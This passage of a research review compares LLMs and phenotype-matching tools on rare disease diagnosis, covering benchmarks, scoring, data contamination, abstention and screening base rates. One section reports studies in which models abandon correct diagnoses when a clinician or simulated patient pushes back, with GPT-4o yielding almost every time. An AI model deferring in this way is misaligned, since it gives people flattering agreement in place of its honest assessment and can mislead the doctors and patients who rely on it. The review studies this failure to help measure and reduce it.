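On RareBench, a public collection of about 1,200 coded cases, Yang and colleagues found that RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 39.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 35.3%, and Exomiser in 23.2%. But Exomiser and RareSeek-R1 included the right disease in their top ten about equally often, in 57.5% and 57.7% of cases.

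LIRICAL, which Yang's team did not test, had the best top-1 recall of any tool when Chen and colleagues ran RareBench. Two LLMs, OpenAI's gpt-oss (55.02%) and RaDaR (53.93%), beat it on top-5 recall. LIRICAL may have had an advantage, because 370 of the RareBench cases come from the set its developers used to test it.

### Letting the model look things up

LLMs do much better when they can consult databases. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* reports that DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.18% of cases on average when it worked from coded findings, about 24 percentage points more than the next best method. On 168 cases that combined several kinds of data, it ranked the right disease first 69.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser.

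Nguyen and colleagues measured what each kind of help contributes. Their system, liteOdyssey, gives an LLM public databases and a written procedure for using them. The procedure has eight phases, in which the model forms a first impression, looks up candidate genes, weighs the evidence for and against each disease, and searches again if some findings remain unexplained. The team developed the procedure on 50 cases, and clinicians approved each revision.

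The researchers gave GPT-5.4 these aids one at a time. The table shows how often it ranked the right disease first. The middle column covers diseases the researchers could not link to an Orphanet entry, many of which are probably new or poorly catalogued.

| What GPT-5.4 had | 370 cases from the LIRICAL set | 150 cases without an Orphanet link | 573 other published cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
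| The findings only | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| A better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The prompt and public databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The full procedure and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Better instructions alone hardly helped. On the 573 cases, most of the gain came from the databases. On the 150 diseases without an Orphanet link, the procedure contributed about as much as the databases. The aids also made up for much of the difference between models. With the same procedure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far smaller open model, reached 57.2% on the 873 cases outside the LIRICAL set, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5.4. But it fell well behind on the LIRICAL cases, at 40.3% compared with 58.6%.

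One of liteOdyssey's tools ranks genes by how well the patient's findings match them. It comes from the Monarch Initiative, the research group that developed Exomiser. Phenotype matching therefore accounts for part of the system's success, and it increasingly makes little sense for a hospital to treat LLMs and phenotype matchers as alternatives.

On the 320 LIRICAL cases that the team had held back, the score still rose from 33.1% to 54.4%, so the 50 development cases do not explain the gain. It is harder to rule out that liteOdyssey found the articles describing the test patients, because those patients come from published papers and the tool can search PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A doctor with a new patient will have no such article to find. DeepRare searches for similar published cases, so it could also find the test patient's own article.

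### Coded findings and full records

All the comparisons with Exomiser so far used findings that experts had coded. What hospitals usually have is pages of notes.

Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on the records of 334 patients at four hospitals. At three of the hospitals, they also ran it on coded findings alone and compared it with DeepRare, which used coded findings in this test and lacked some of its usual sources. The scores are top-5 recall.

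| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, coded findings | DeepRare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| KK, Singapore | 61 | 48.1% | – | – |

RaDaR did far better than DeepRare with the full record, but with coded findings DeepRare beat it at two of the three hospitals, so most of RaDaR's advantage came from having the full record to read. The smaller hospitals' figures are also imprecise. Xijing had only 27 patients, so the true rate there could plausibly be from 66% to 93%.

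Yang and colleagues found an even steeper drop on 4,306 hospital records. RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when given the full text and in 19.2% when given coded findings. Exomiser ranked it first in 5.7%, compared with 35.5% on Reese's expertly coded cases. A program had extracted the codes from the notes and picked up many findings unrelated to the rare disease.

To see how much these irrelevant findings mattered, the team removed every code that did not appear in the profile of the patient's actual disease. Among patients who had more than four relevant findings, Exomiser's top-5 recall rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. No doctor could do this without already knowing the diagnosis, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what cleaner coding could achieve for those patients.

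RareSeek-R1's top-5 recall for the same group fell from 84.0% with the full text to 73.4% with only the relevant codes, so the notes must contain useful evidence that the codes leave out. Yang and colleagues reviewed the model's reasoning in cases it got right and found that, for a typical patient, 23.1% of the features it cited had no HPO term. Many of these features were scan results or procedures. One was treatment with sildenafil, which doctors often prescribe for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

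That example also suggests a reason to be cautious about full-record scores. If a patient is already taking sildenafil for this condition, a doctor has done part of the diagnostic work, and the model can read the result in the notes. Some of the gap between scores on full records and on coded findings may exist because the full records show what doctors already suspected.

### Early and late in the investigation

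RareArena, a large collection of case reports that Chen and colleagues helped to build, comes in two versions. Reports in the early version stop before any diagnostic test, such as genome sequencing, while those in the late version continue until just before the final diagnosis. On cases held back from training, RaDaR's top-5 recall was 42.53% in the early version and 70.34% in the late one. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.52% in the early version.

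The comparison is inexact because the late version of RareArena has fewer than half as many cases as the early one. But the early score is the relevant one for a first visit, when the doctor still has to decide which tests to order.

Yang and colleagues fed RareSeek-R1 their hospital records one part at a time:

| Information so far | Right disease ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| Main complaint | 47.5% |
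| + history of the illness | 56.1% |
| + family history | 52.0% |
| + physical examination | 54.3% |
| + specialist examination | 52.3% |
| + laboratory tests, scans and other investigations | 68.4% |

Apart from the complaint, the tests made the largest difference. The score fell slightly when the team added family history and the specialist examination, but it also fell when they removed either one from the complete record.

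A score of 47.5% from the main complaint alone is surprisingly high, because a complaint such as "tired for three months" could fit hundreds of diseases. One possible reason is that patients who reach a specialist hospital have often had tests elsewhere, so the complaint in their notes may already mention an abnormal result. The score would probably be lower if a family doctor entered only the first sentence a patient said.

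A tool that cannot yet name the disease may still help with the referral. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 chose a suitable specialty from first-visit information in 71.4% of cases.

### Patients with many other findings

Published cases tend to leave out findings that don't bear on the diagnosis. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from ordinary hospital notes instead. They took 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records, and used an LLM-based program to search the notes for rare diseases. Four medical students checked the results, and the team kept 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed.

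The same program extracted an average of 128 findings per patient from the discharge summaries, eight times as many as in Reese's cases. Five open models then had to list the ten most likely rare diseases. The best was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. It found 20% of the diseases with its first suggestion, 36% with its first five and 40% with all ten.

The 40% figure is a share of all 192 diseases recorded, and some patients had more than one rare disease. Counted by patient, Llama's top-10 score was 35%.

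This test was easy in one respect. Doctors had written the discharge summaries after the hospital stay, often knowing the diagnosis, and the findings came from the same notes. The prompt also included an instruction to look for rare diseases. The hard part was picking out the few findings that mattered. Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that nearly all patients had at least one finding from the profile of their disease, but the models succeeded mainly when a patient's findings overlapped heavily with that profile. The study did not include a recent commercial model or one with access to databases, so it does not show how well the best current systems would perform.

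The Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients were difficult in another way, because a standard work-up had already failed to explain their illnesses. The 515 patients had 447 different diagnoses. GPT-5.3 alone ranked the correct diagnosis first in 16.7% of cases and in the top five in 25.6%. With liteOdyssey, which the team had adapted on 50 of these patients, the figures rose to 20.4% and 31.8%.

Top-1 recall rose by less than 4 points, compared with 33 points on the published cases. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the complexity of these patients' illnesses, many of which affect several organs in unusual ways. The small gain makes it doubtful that a large improvement on published cases will carry over to the patients who most need help. Results have improved somewhat since an earlier study of 90 Network patients, in which GPT-4o gave the exact diagnosis in 13.3% of cases,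 but the two groups of patients may not be comparable.

All 515 patients eventually received a diagnosis from the Network. Researchers cannot score a tool on undiagnosed patients because there is no confirmed diagnosis to check against, so even this test leaves out the hardest cases.

Li's 40 orthopaedic descriptions are at the other extreme. The diseases come from a Chinese government list limited to conditions with clear diagnostic criteria and a feasible treatment. Each description concisely gave the main symptoms of its disease, with no unrelated findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-5.0 each scored 90%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.5%. These results show that the models can recognise the diseases when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. With only 40 cases, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate as low as 77%.

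### Cases the model may have read

If an LLM read a patient's case report during training, it might recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Chimirri and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4o had access to some of their published cases. Chen and colleagues cannot rule out the same problem for RaDaR, although the RareArena cases are reworded versions of the original reports.

Memorisation probably has a modest effect on the results for the coded cases. GPT-4o failed to rank the right disease first in four-fifths of them, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers. A list of 14 standard terms also looks very little like the prose of the original report, so it gives the model less to recognise than a test that keeps the report's wording.

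Phenotype matchers have a similar problem, which gets less attention. A disease's profile may be based partly on the published report that describes the test patient. If the disease is known from only seven patients, that one patient is a substantial part of the profile. This would inflate Exomiser's score on Reese's cases, though nobody has measured by how much.

Private hospital records largely avoid both problems. RareSeek-R1 did at least as well on records from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data (71.9% of 283 cases) as on records from those that had (68.4%). This is good evidence that it had not merely learned patterns specific to the hospitals it was trained on.

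### How researchers mark the answers

Studies differ on whether a broader disease name counts as correct. Suppose a patient has geleophysic dysplasia type 2, a rare skeletal disorder, and the tool answers "geleophysic dysplasia". Reese and colleagues would mark this correct. Chen and colleagues would give it 1 point out of 2 in RareArena, where they accept a broader name if fewer than ten diseases fall under it, but in their hospital test they accepted only the exact disease or a synonym. Li and colleagues also rejected broader names, so they marked "dystonia" wrong for a patient with primary hereditary dystonia.

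Reese's rule suits a test without genetic data, but a stricter rule would give the same answers a lower score. This may partly explain why Exomiser scored 35.5% in one study but 27.0% in Yang and colleagues' study, where the main measure required an exact match with the disease's Orphanet code.

Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier tests of LLMs on diagnostic cases, and 34 of them used human judges to mark the answers. The judges often disagree. In one study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two scorers gave the same mark only 66% of the time.

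One of the journal's patients had a heart attack related to pregnancy, and GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a different heart disease that also occurs around childbirth. The answer is wrong, but it might have led a doctor to refer the patient to the right specialist, so scorers might disagree about whether it deserves partial credit.

Reese and colleagues scored the answers with software, which looked up each one in Mondo, a catalogue that links the different names and codes for a disease, and checked whether the entry matched the diagnosis. This removed the scorers' judgement, but the software found no entry for 6% of the LLMs' answers and so gave them no credit. This problem doesn't affect Exomiser, because it returns codes. These answers are probably too few to account for Exomiser's 12-point lead.

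How a study counts unanswered cases can also change its results. In the ten-language study, GPT-4o got 978 cases right in both English and Turkish, but its reported score was slightly higher in Turkish because the team left out the 108 Turkish cases in which it gave no usable diagnosis. English had only one such case. For a doctor, a refusal is no more useful than a wrong answer, although it may be safer.

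A growing number of teams use a second LLM to judge the answers. For RareArena, GPT-4o marked them, and its agreement with two clinicians on the first suggestion was 0.95 and 0.97. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the top five suggestions, agreement fell to 0.83 and 0.87, close to the 0.89 between the two clinicians.

LLM judges may favour answers from their own family of models, so Nguyen and colleagues always used a judge from a different family. They also checked every answer by its code in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. The two methods usually gave similar results. GPT-5.4 alone, for example, scored 35.1% on the LIRICAL cases with the judge and 34.3% with the code check. But on the 150 diseases without an Orphanet link, the judge accepted 16 answers and the code check only nine. The judge's count may be more accurate, because LLMs often get such codes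 wrong even when they give the right name, but the judge may also have accepted some wrong answers.

The team also had physicians check the marking for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network patients. Two physicians scored 240 answers from 0 to 5 without knowing which system had produced them, and they disagreed on 66. Most of the disagreements must have been small, because their agreement was 0.91 on a statistic that penalises large differences more heavily. After a third physician settled the disputes, the team estimated that liteOdyssey had named the exact diagnosis for 31.8% of patients, the same as its top-5 recall according to the LLM judge. Including near misses raised the figure to 41.1%.

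## When do the tools miss rare diseases?

A tool can leave a rare disease off its list of possible diagnoses for four reasons. It may have no information about the disease. It may have the information but rank common diseases higher. The finding that would reveal the disease may not be in the record yet. Or the doctor or patient may have steered the tool towards another diagnosis. These problems need different remedies, since a larger database will not help if the doctor has not ordered the test that would reveal the disease.

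### Diseases the tool doesn't know

A tool with a fixed list of diseases, such as RareScale's small model, can't name any disease outside that list. The main version of MoBayes, a diagnostic system tested mainly on simulated patients, covers only 49 diseases (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, *MOBAYES*, 2026). An LLM's limits are harder to see, because nobody has a list of the diseases its training text left out.

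Missing knowledge probably explains few of the errors that stronger LLMs make on difficult cases. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorts 928 wrong answers that seven LLMs gave about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. Reviewers blamed missing knowledge for 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's. Among the stronger models of 2024, they blamed it for none of Claude 3 Opus's or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 4% of GPT-4o's. Most of these three models' errors came from overlooking or misreading important clues. Missing knowledge would presumably matter more for the 2,840 diseases known only from single cases or families.

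A model can also have the right information about a rare disease and fail to use it. Kesmen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 how often each symptom occurs in each of 18 diseases, and generated simulated patients from a separate set of its answers. GPT-5.4 then interviewed 50 of these patients, whose symptoms roughly matched its own descriptions of their diseases. On a 100-point scale that combines accuracy with willingness to give a diagnosis, it scored 95 for common diseases and 75 for rare ones. MoBayes, which applied Bayes' rule to GPT-5.4's symptom figures, scored 83 for common diseases and 84 for rare ones. The groups were small, but the results suggest that GPT-5.4 had trouble with these rare diseases because it weighed the evidence poorly.

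### Known diseases that rank too low

A disease's rank depends partly on the tool's assumptions about the kind of patient. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) the same 322 cases under three descriptions. The cases came from "Diagnosis Please", a quiz in the journal *Radiology*. The model received each patient's history and the written captions to the scans, and had to name the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

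One of the three prompts gave no context. Another said that the case came from a quiz for radiologists, where rare diseases, odd presentations and mimics were likely and typical cases of common diseases were unlikely. The third told the model to act as a primary care physician seeing a patient in the clinic.

| Description of the case | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis among the three |
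| --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 57.8% | 64.9% |
| Quiz case | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Primary care | 52.8% | 59.9% |

The model gave 33 fewer correct answers when the prompt described the cases as primary care instead of a quiz. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either change in the right-hand column, although the team ran each prompt only once.

One of the 322 patients had SAPHO syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease of the bones, joints and skin. With no context, Claude ranked it third, behind metastatic melanoma and a spinal infection. Claude ranked SAPHO first in the quiz version. In the primary care version, it listed metastatic melanoma, osteomyelitis (a bone infection) and diskitis (an infection of a spinal disc), but not SAPHO.

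A model that ranks a rare disease lower when the prompt describes a primary care patient may be reasoning soundly about base rates. Suppose the findings fit SAPHO syndrome 20 times better than they fit a bone infection. If a quiz features the two equally often, the odds are 20 to 1 for SAPHO. If a clinic sees 200 bone infections for every case of SAPHO, the same findings leave the odds at 10 to 1 for infection, so a model that follows Bayes' rule would move SAPHO down the list. The model's score drops in this test because the prompt was false and every case came from a quiz. On real primary care patients, the same shift might raise the score.

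Fukushima and colleagues think LLMs may be using something like Bayesian principles. In their experiment, the model's answers moved in the right direction, but the experiment included no primary care patients, so it couldn't show whether they moved by the right amount. The SAPHO list gives some reason for doubt, because metastatic melanoma in bone stayed in first place even though it is also an unusual finding for a family doctor. The model may simply have associated "primary care" with the names of better-known diseases.

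Describing the setting only as "primary care" in a prompt can mislead the tool when four specialists have already failed to diagnose the patient, even if the label is accurate for the clinic. Those failed investigations have ruled out many common diseases, so a rare one is more likely than it is for the clinic's average patient. If the doctor leaves them out, the tool starts with too low an estimate of the odds of a rare disease.

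MoBayes uses an LLM to talk with the patient and a separate program to track the probability of each disease. The program starts with an explicit probability for each disease, updates it with Bayes' rule and picks the next question. Kesmen and colleagues compared the system with GPT-5.4 alone on 50 simulated patients. They split the 49 diseases into three groups by how common each is, so "rare" here means only rarer than the others in the set.

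| Disease group | Simulated patients | GPT-5.4 alone, ranked first | MoBayes, ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 most common | 20 | 55% | 90% |
| 17 in the middle | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| 16 rarest | 13 | 54% | 69% |

Kesmen and colleagues write that the LLM alone gets much worse on rare diseases, but their table hardly supports this. GPT-5.4 did about equally badly on common and rare diseases, while MoBayes fell from 90% to 69%. GPT-5.4 declined only among patients for whom it committed to a diagnosis, with accuracy of 60% for common diseases and 50% for rare ones. The rare group had 13 patients, so one patient moves the score by nearly 8 points, and the sample is much too small to support a claim about rare diseases.

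In a smaller test within the study, the team ran MoBayes once with starting probabilities that matched how common each disease was in the data, and once with the same starting probability for every disease. Equal probabilities raised the number of correct diagnoses in the rare group from 8 to 10 out of 13, but lowered it in the middle group from 13 to 11 out of 17. Overall accuracy was 70% both times. These numbers are also tiny, but they show that a tool adjusted to find more rare diseases may diagnose fewer other patients correctly.

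### Before the telling finding is in the record

At a first visit, a tool may rank the diseases sensibly and still miss the right one, because nothing in the record points to it yet. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compared a common disease with a rare one as the evidence came in. The common disease was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The rare one was relapsing polychondritis (RP), in which the immune system attacks cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and airways. (Retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, has the same abbreviation.)

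Four Chinese models received 28 published Chinese cases of each disease, reworded to sound more like patients talking. The models proposed diagnoses from the initial information, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examination and test results.

| Model | COPD, initial | COPD, final | RP, initial | RP, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
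| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

The later results made little difference for COPD but more than doubled every model's score for relapsing polychondritis. Doubao had relapsing polychondritis among its three initial suggestions in 12 cases but gave it as the final diagnosis in 22, so in at least 10 cases it left the disease off the initial list and identified it later. The same calculation gives at least 8 cases for DeepSeek. In those cases, the models needed more findings about the patient to reach the diagnosis, but no more medical knowledge.

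But the full record did not rescue everyone. The four models still gave 55 wrong final diagnoses for relapsing polychondritis, in which Wang and colleagues counted 61 errors of reasoning:

| Error | Times found |
| --- | --- |
| Neglecting negative findings | 21 |
| Missing a specific feature in the record | 14 |
| Blaming a finding on the wrong cause | 9 |
| Preferring a common disease despite clues to the rare one | 9 |
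| Failing to connect signs in different organs | 8 |

A model neglects a negative finding when, for example, it keeps an infection at the top of its list after the test for it comes back negative. This error is especially harmful in rare diseases, because doctors often diagnose them by ruling out more common ones. Suppose an infection starts out 10 times as likely as relapsing polychondritis. If only 5% of infected patients would test negative, while nearly everyone with relapsing polychondritis would, a negative result makes the rare disease twice as likely as the infection. A model that ignores the result still rates the infection as 10 times as likely. None of the 12 wrong answers on COPD involved this error.

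The study can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity. Relapsing polychondritis affects several organs, while COPD mainly affects the lungs, so relapsing polychondritis would be harder to recognise even if the two were equally common. The four models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle negative findings better.

The weakness early in a case extends beyond rare diseases. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, presented one stage at a time. The models' failure rate on questions about the early differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Yet every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group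 that ran the study. Rao told Fierce Healthcare, in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because the marking was strict. The questions asked the models to select every option that applied, and an answer failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time, and fail the other 80%. The news report's claim that every model failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time overstates what this marking shows.

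In the team's statistical analysis, which used a more lenient calculation, accuracy on differential-diagnosis questions was still about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final-diagnosis questions. The team left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the best available configurations might have done better. Because the cases weren't chosen for rarity, the study provides little evidence of how often a model would leave out a particular rare disease.

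### When the user has another diagnosis in mind

Doctors usually have some possible diagnoses in mind when they consult a tool, and they may type them in. If they have not thought of the rare disease, their list steers the tool toward other diseases.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's list of possible diagnoses affects a model's own list, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study tested 21 variants of eight models, which differed mostly in the amount of reasoning used. Each variant first produced a list from the case alone, then saw the case again with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

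When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must come from copying the list. When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, but they varied widely. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell from 75.5% to 65.1% with reasoning turned off, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's rate showed no meaningful drop.

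The team also had a simulated clinician argue with the models about their chosen diagnosis. The table shows how often they gave way.

| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly everything, so its agreement gave the clinician almost no information. GPT-5 with reasoning stuck to its right answers but also to most of its wrong ones, so a specialist who correctly suspects a rare disease would often fail to change its answer.

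Patients can also steer a tool toward a wrong diagnosis. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, simulated patients who described their symptoms and then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding new facts. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the patient's diagnosis became the model's first choice in 23.2% of conversations. In another 19.5%, the model switched to a third disease. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude at the time of the study, did better than most. When the wrong diagnosis was a close rival of the right one, Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations and Sonnet in 10.7%. Even so, Luna changed its first choice in 41.5% and Sonnet in 29.5%.

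The most persuasive simulated patient said that the case was rare and that doctors had dismissed it for years. Models adopted this patient's wrong diagnosis in 43.0% of conversations on average. Llama 3.1 8B did so most often (71.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5 least often (9.3%). Many people with a real rare disease could truthfully tell the same story. If they have settled on the wrong disease, telling it may help move the right one out of first place on the model's list. When a simulated patient only expressed doubt and suggested no other diagnosis, models changed their first choice in 65.0% of conversations.

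These conversations are harsher than most real ones. An LLM played every patient, and the team turned off the models' reasoning modes, which made GPT-5 easier to sway in Lopez's study. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) put six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, under similar pressure. Their simulated patients stressed whatever fitted their mistaken self-diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 percentage points, and more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's self-diagnosis.

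The two teams that tried remedies got different results from prompting. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident, or told the model that the clinician was inexperienced. Either change recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had dropped, without losing the benefit of a good list. Zuo and colleagues found that prompts gave their older models only small, uneven gains. Accuracy rose more, by about 10 to 39 points for most models, when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis.

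Lopez and colleagues also recommend a remedy that needs no engineering. If a model agrees too easily with doctors, they can ask for its list of possible diagnoses before typing in their own suspicions.

### Signalling that no known disease fits

A tool that can't find the right disease could still help by abstaining (giving no diagnosis). It should abstain if the evidence is insufficient or if the patient has a disease it doesn't cover. Most research on abstention deals with the first case, but the second is often the harder problem for rare diseases.

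The simplest way to withhold uncertain diagnoses is to set a probability threshold. MoBayes gives a diagnosis only if one disease's probability passes a threshold that the user can set. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handling the conversation, the system diagnosed all 50 simulated patients without a threshold and got 37 right. With a threshold of 95%, it diagnosed 29 and got 28 right. The threshold prevented 12 of the 13 errors but also withheld nine correct diagnoses.

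However, all 50 patients had one of the 49 diseases in the catalogue. MoBayes divides a total probability of 100% among those diseases, so if a patient had a disease outside the catalogue, a similar-looking one in it could pass the threshold. LIRICAL avoids this problem because its probabilities can all be low at once.

LLMs have no comparable built-in figure, and their stated confidence is a poor substitute. The models in Manoranjan's study rated nearly all their leading diagnoses 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers have therefore tried adding an option to multiple-choice questions that lets the model decline to pick any of the listed answers. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that how often models chose this option depended heavily on its wording. They chose it most often when it was worded as a rejection of all the listed answers, less often as an admission of not knowing, and least often as a request for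 help, which they chose less often on average than random guessing would have. A doctor who wants to be warned when no listed diagnosis fits may therefore do better to offer "none of these" than "I need help".

Models also don't reliably abstain on the right questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 22% of ordinary medical questions and 28% of questions altered to test abstention. After seeing a few worked examples, it abstained on 1% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the altered ones. Without examples, the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B abstained slightly less often on the altered questions than on the ordinary ones. Much larger models may do better.

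The same study measures uncertainty by how many candidate answers a tool lists, using a method called conformal prediction. Developers use cases with known answers to work out how many candidates the tool must list to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A hard case gets a longer list, which serves as a warning. With one version of the method, Qwen3-14B's average list grew from 2.9 answers on ordinary questions to 3.4 on altered ones. The chosen rate is guaranteed only if new patients resemble the cases used to set it, and even a long list will miss the right disease if it is not among the candidates the tool can choose from.

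A diagnostic tool sometimes has enough information to answer even when a patient's record is incomplete. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for assuming that a tool should always abstain when information is missing. A patient's risk score may already be high enough to justify treatment, whatever the missing item turns out to be. Similarly, three strong findings may settle a rare diagnosis before the last blood test returns, so a tool that waited for a complete record would add to the delay in diagnosis.

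*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether three recent models would make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. Each model was given 50 simulated patients with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis for 92% of patients, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in half the cases, although none remained.

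Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's three choices with a simple choice between diagnosing and abstaining. With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones. It also made some new errors, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. The models were given a list of possible diseases that always included the right one, so the test could not show whether they would notice if it were missing.

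Image classifiers also have difficulty detecting diseases that were absent from their training data. They can assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis in these cases, so a low top probability is an unreliable warning. Developers can instead set a cut-off for how closely an image must match known ones, or group assorted rare conditions into an "other" class and train the network to recognise that something is unusual without naming it. All these methods are better at detecting a photograph of a shoe than the case that matters, a rare rash that looks like eczema.

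Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 skin photographs show a disease outside the classifier's training set, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. It would flag 8 photographs of unfamiliar diseases and 99 others, so only about 1 warning in 13 would be right. A clinic could still use the warnings to decide which photographs a dermatologist should see, if it had the staff to review all 107.

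## When do the tools suggest rare diseases too often?

A tool suggests rare diseases too often when following up its suggestions does more harm than good. This depends on how probable the disease is and how much the follow-up test could help or harm the patient.

### The threshold for a test

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. A test brings some benefit if the patient has the disease, and does some harm, through pain, cost or worry, if the patient does not. On average, testing does more good than harm if p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm. Solving for p gives the probability above which the test is worth doing:

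**p\* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)**

The table applies this to two invented diseases, with harm and benefit in days of healthy life.

| | Treatable emergency | Untreatable disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Blood test | Surgical biopsy |
| Harm to a patient without the disease | 1 day | 10 days |
| Benefit to a patient with the disease | 3,000 days | 30 days |
| Threshold, p\* | 1 in 3,001 | 1 in 4 |

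The 1-in-560 chance in the earlier rash example is well above the threshold for the emergency and far below the threshold for the untreatable disease, so a tool should suggest the blood test but not the biopsy. Diagnosing the untreatable disease can still end a long search and help a family plan, but a benefit of 30 days is too small to justify surgery at those odds.

A disease can be worth mentioning even when it is too unlikely to justify testing. A mention may simply prompt the doctor to ask whether a relative had the same symptoms, which takes a minute and may raise or lower the probability enough to settle whether to test. But ten such mentions for every patient would take up much of a short appointment.

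### RareAlert at lower base rates

RareAlert is the screening model in RareLens. Its developers want clinics to run it at every first visit. In *RareAlert*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call such universal screening the only viable way to reduce diagnostic delay.

The table shows the expected results for 10,000 visits, given the tool's published sensitivity of 0.778 and specificity of 0.935, at the 27% base rate in its test data and at lower base rates.

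| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed patients | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | 2,101 | 474 | 599 | 82% |
| 4% | 311 | 624 | 89 | 33% |
| 1% | 78 | 644 | 22 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 649 | 2 | 1.2% |

The row that applies to a family practice is uncertain. Between 3.5% and 5.9% of people have a rare disease, but many of them already have a diagnosis, and others see the doctor about something unrelated, such as a cough. An undiagnosed rare disease therefore probably explains well under 4% of visits.

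Even at 1%, RareAlert may not be suggesting rare diseases too often, despite its false alarms. That depends on whether its PPV is above p\*. With 644 false alarms for 78 true ones, following up does more good than harm if the benefit to a patient with a rare disease is more than about eight times the harm to a patient without one. A second look at the notes would easily meet that condition, but sequencing every flagged patient's genome might not.

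A doctor can't tell from an alarm for "a rare disease" which test to order. RareLens passes patients flagged by RareAlert to a second module, which lists possible diagnoses. However, Chen and colleagues developed and tested that module only on patients with rare diseases. When they tested the whole system, they counted a patient without a rare disease as a failure if RareAlert flagged them, and did not pass that patient to the second module, so the results don't show what it would suggest for the 644 patients with false alarms.

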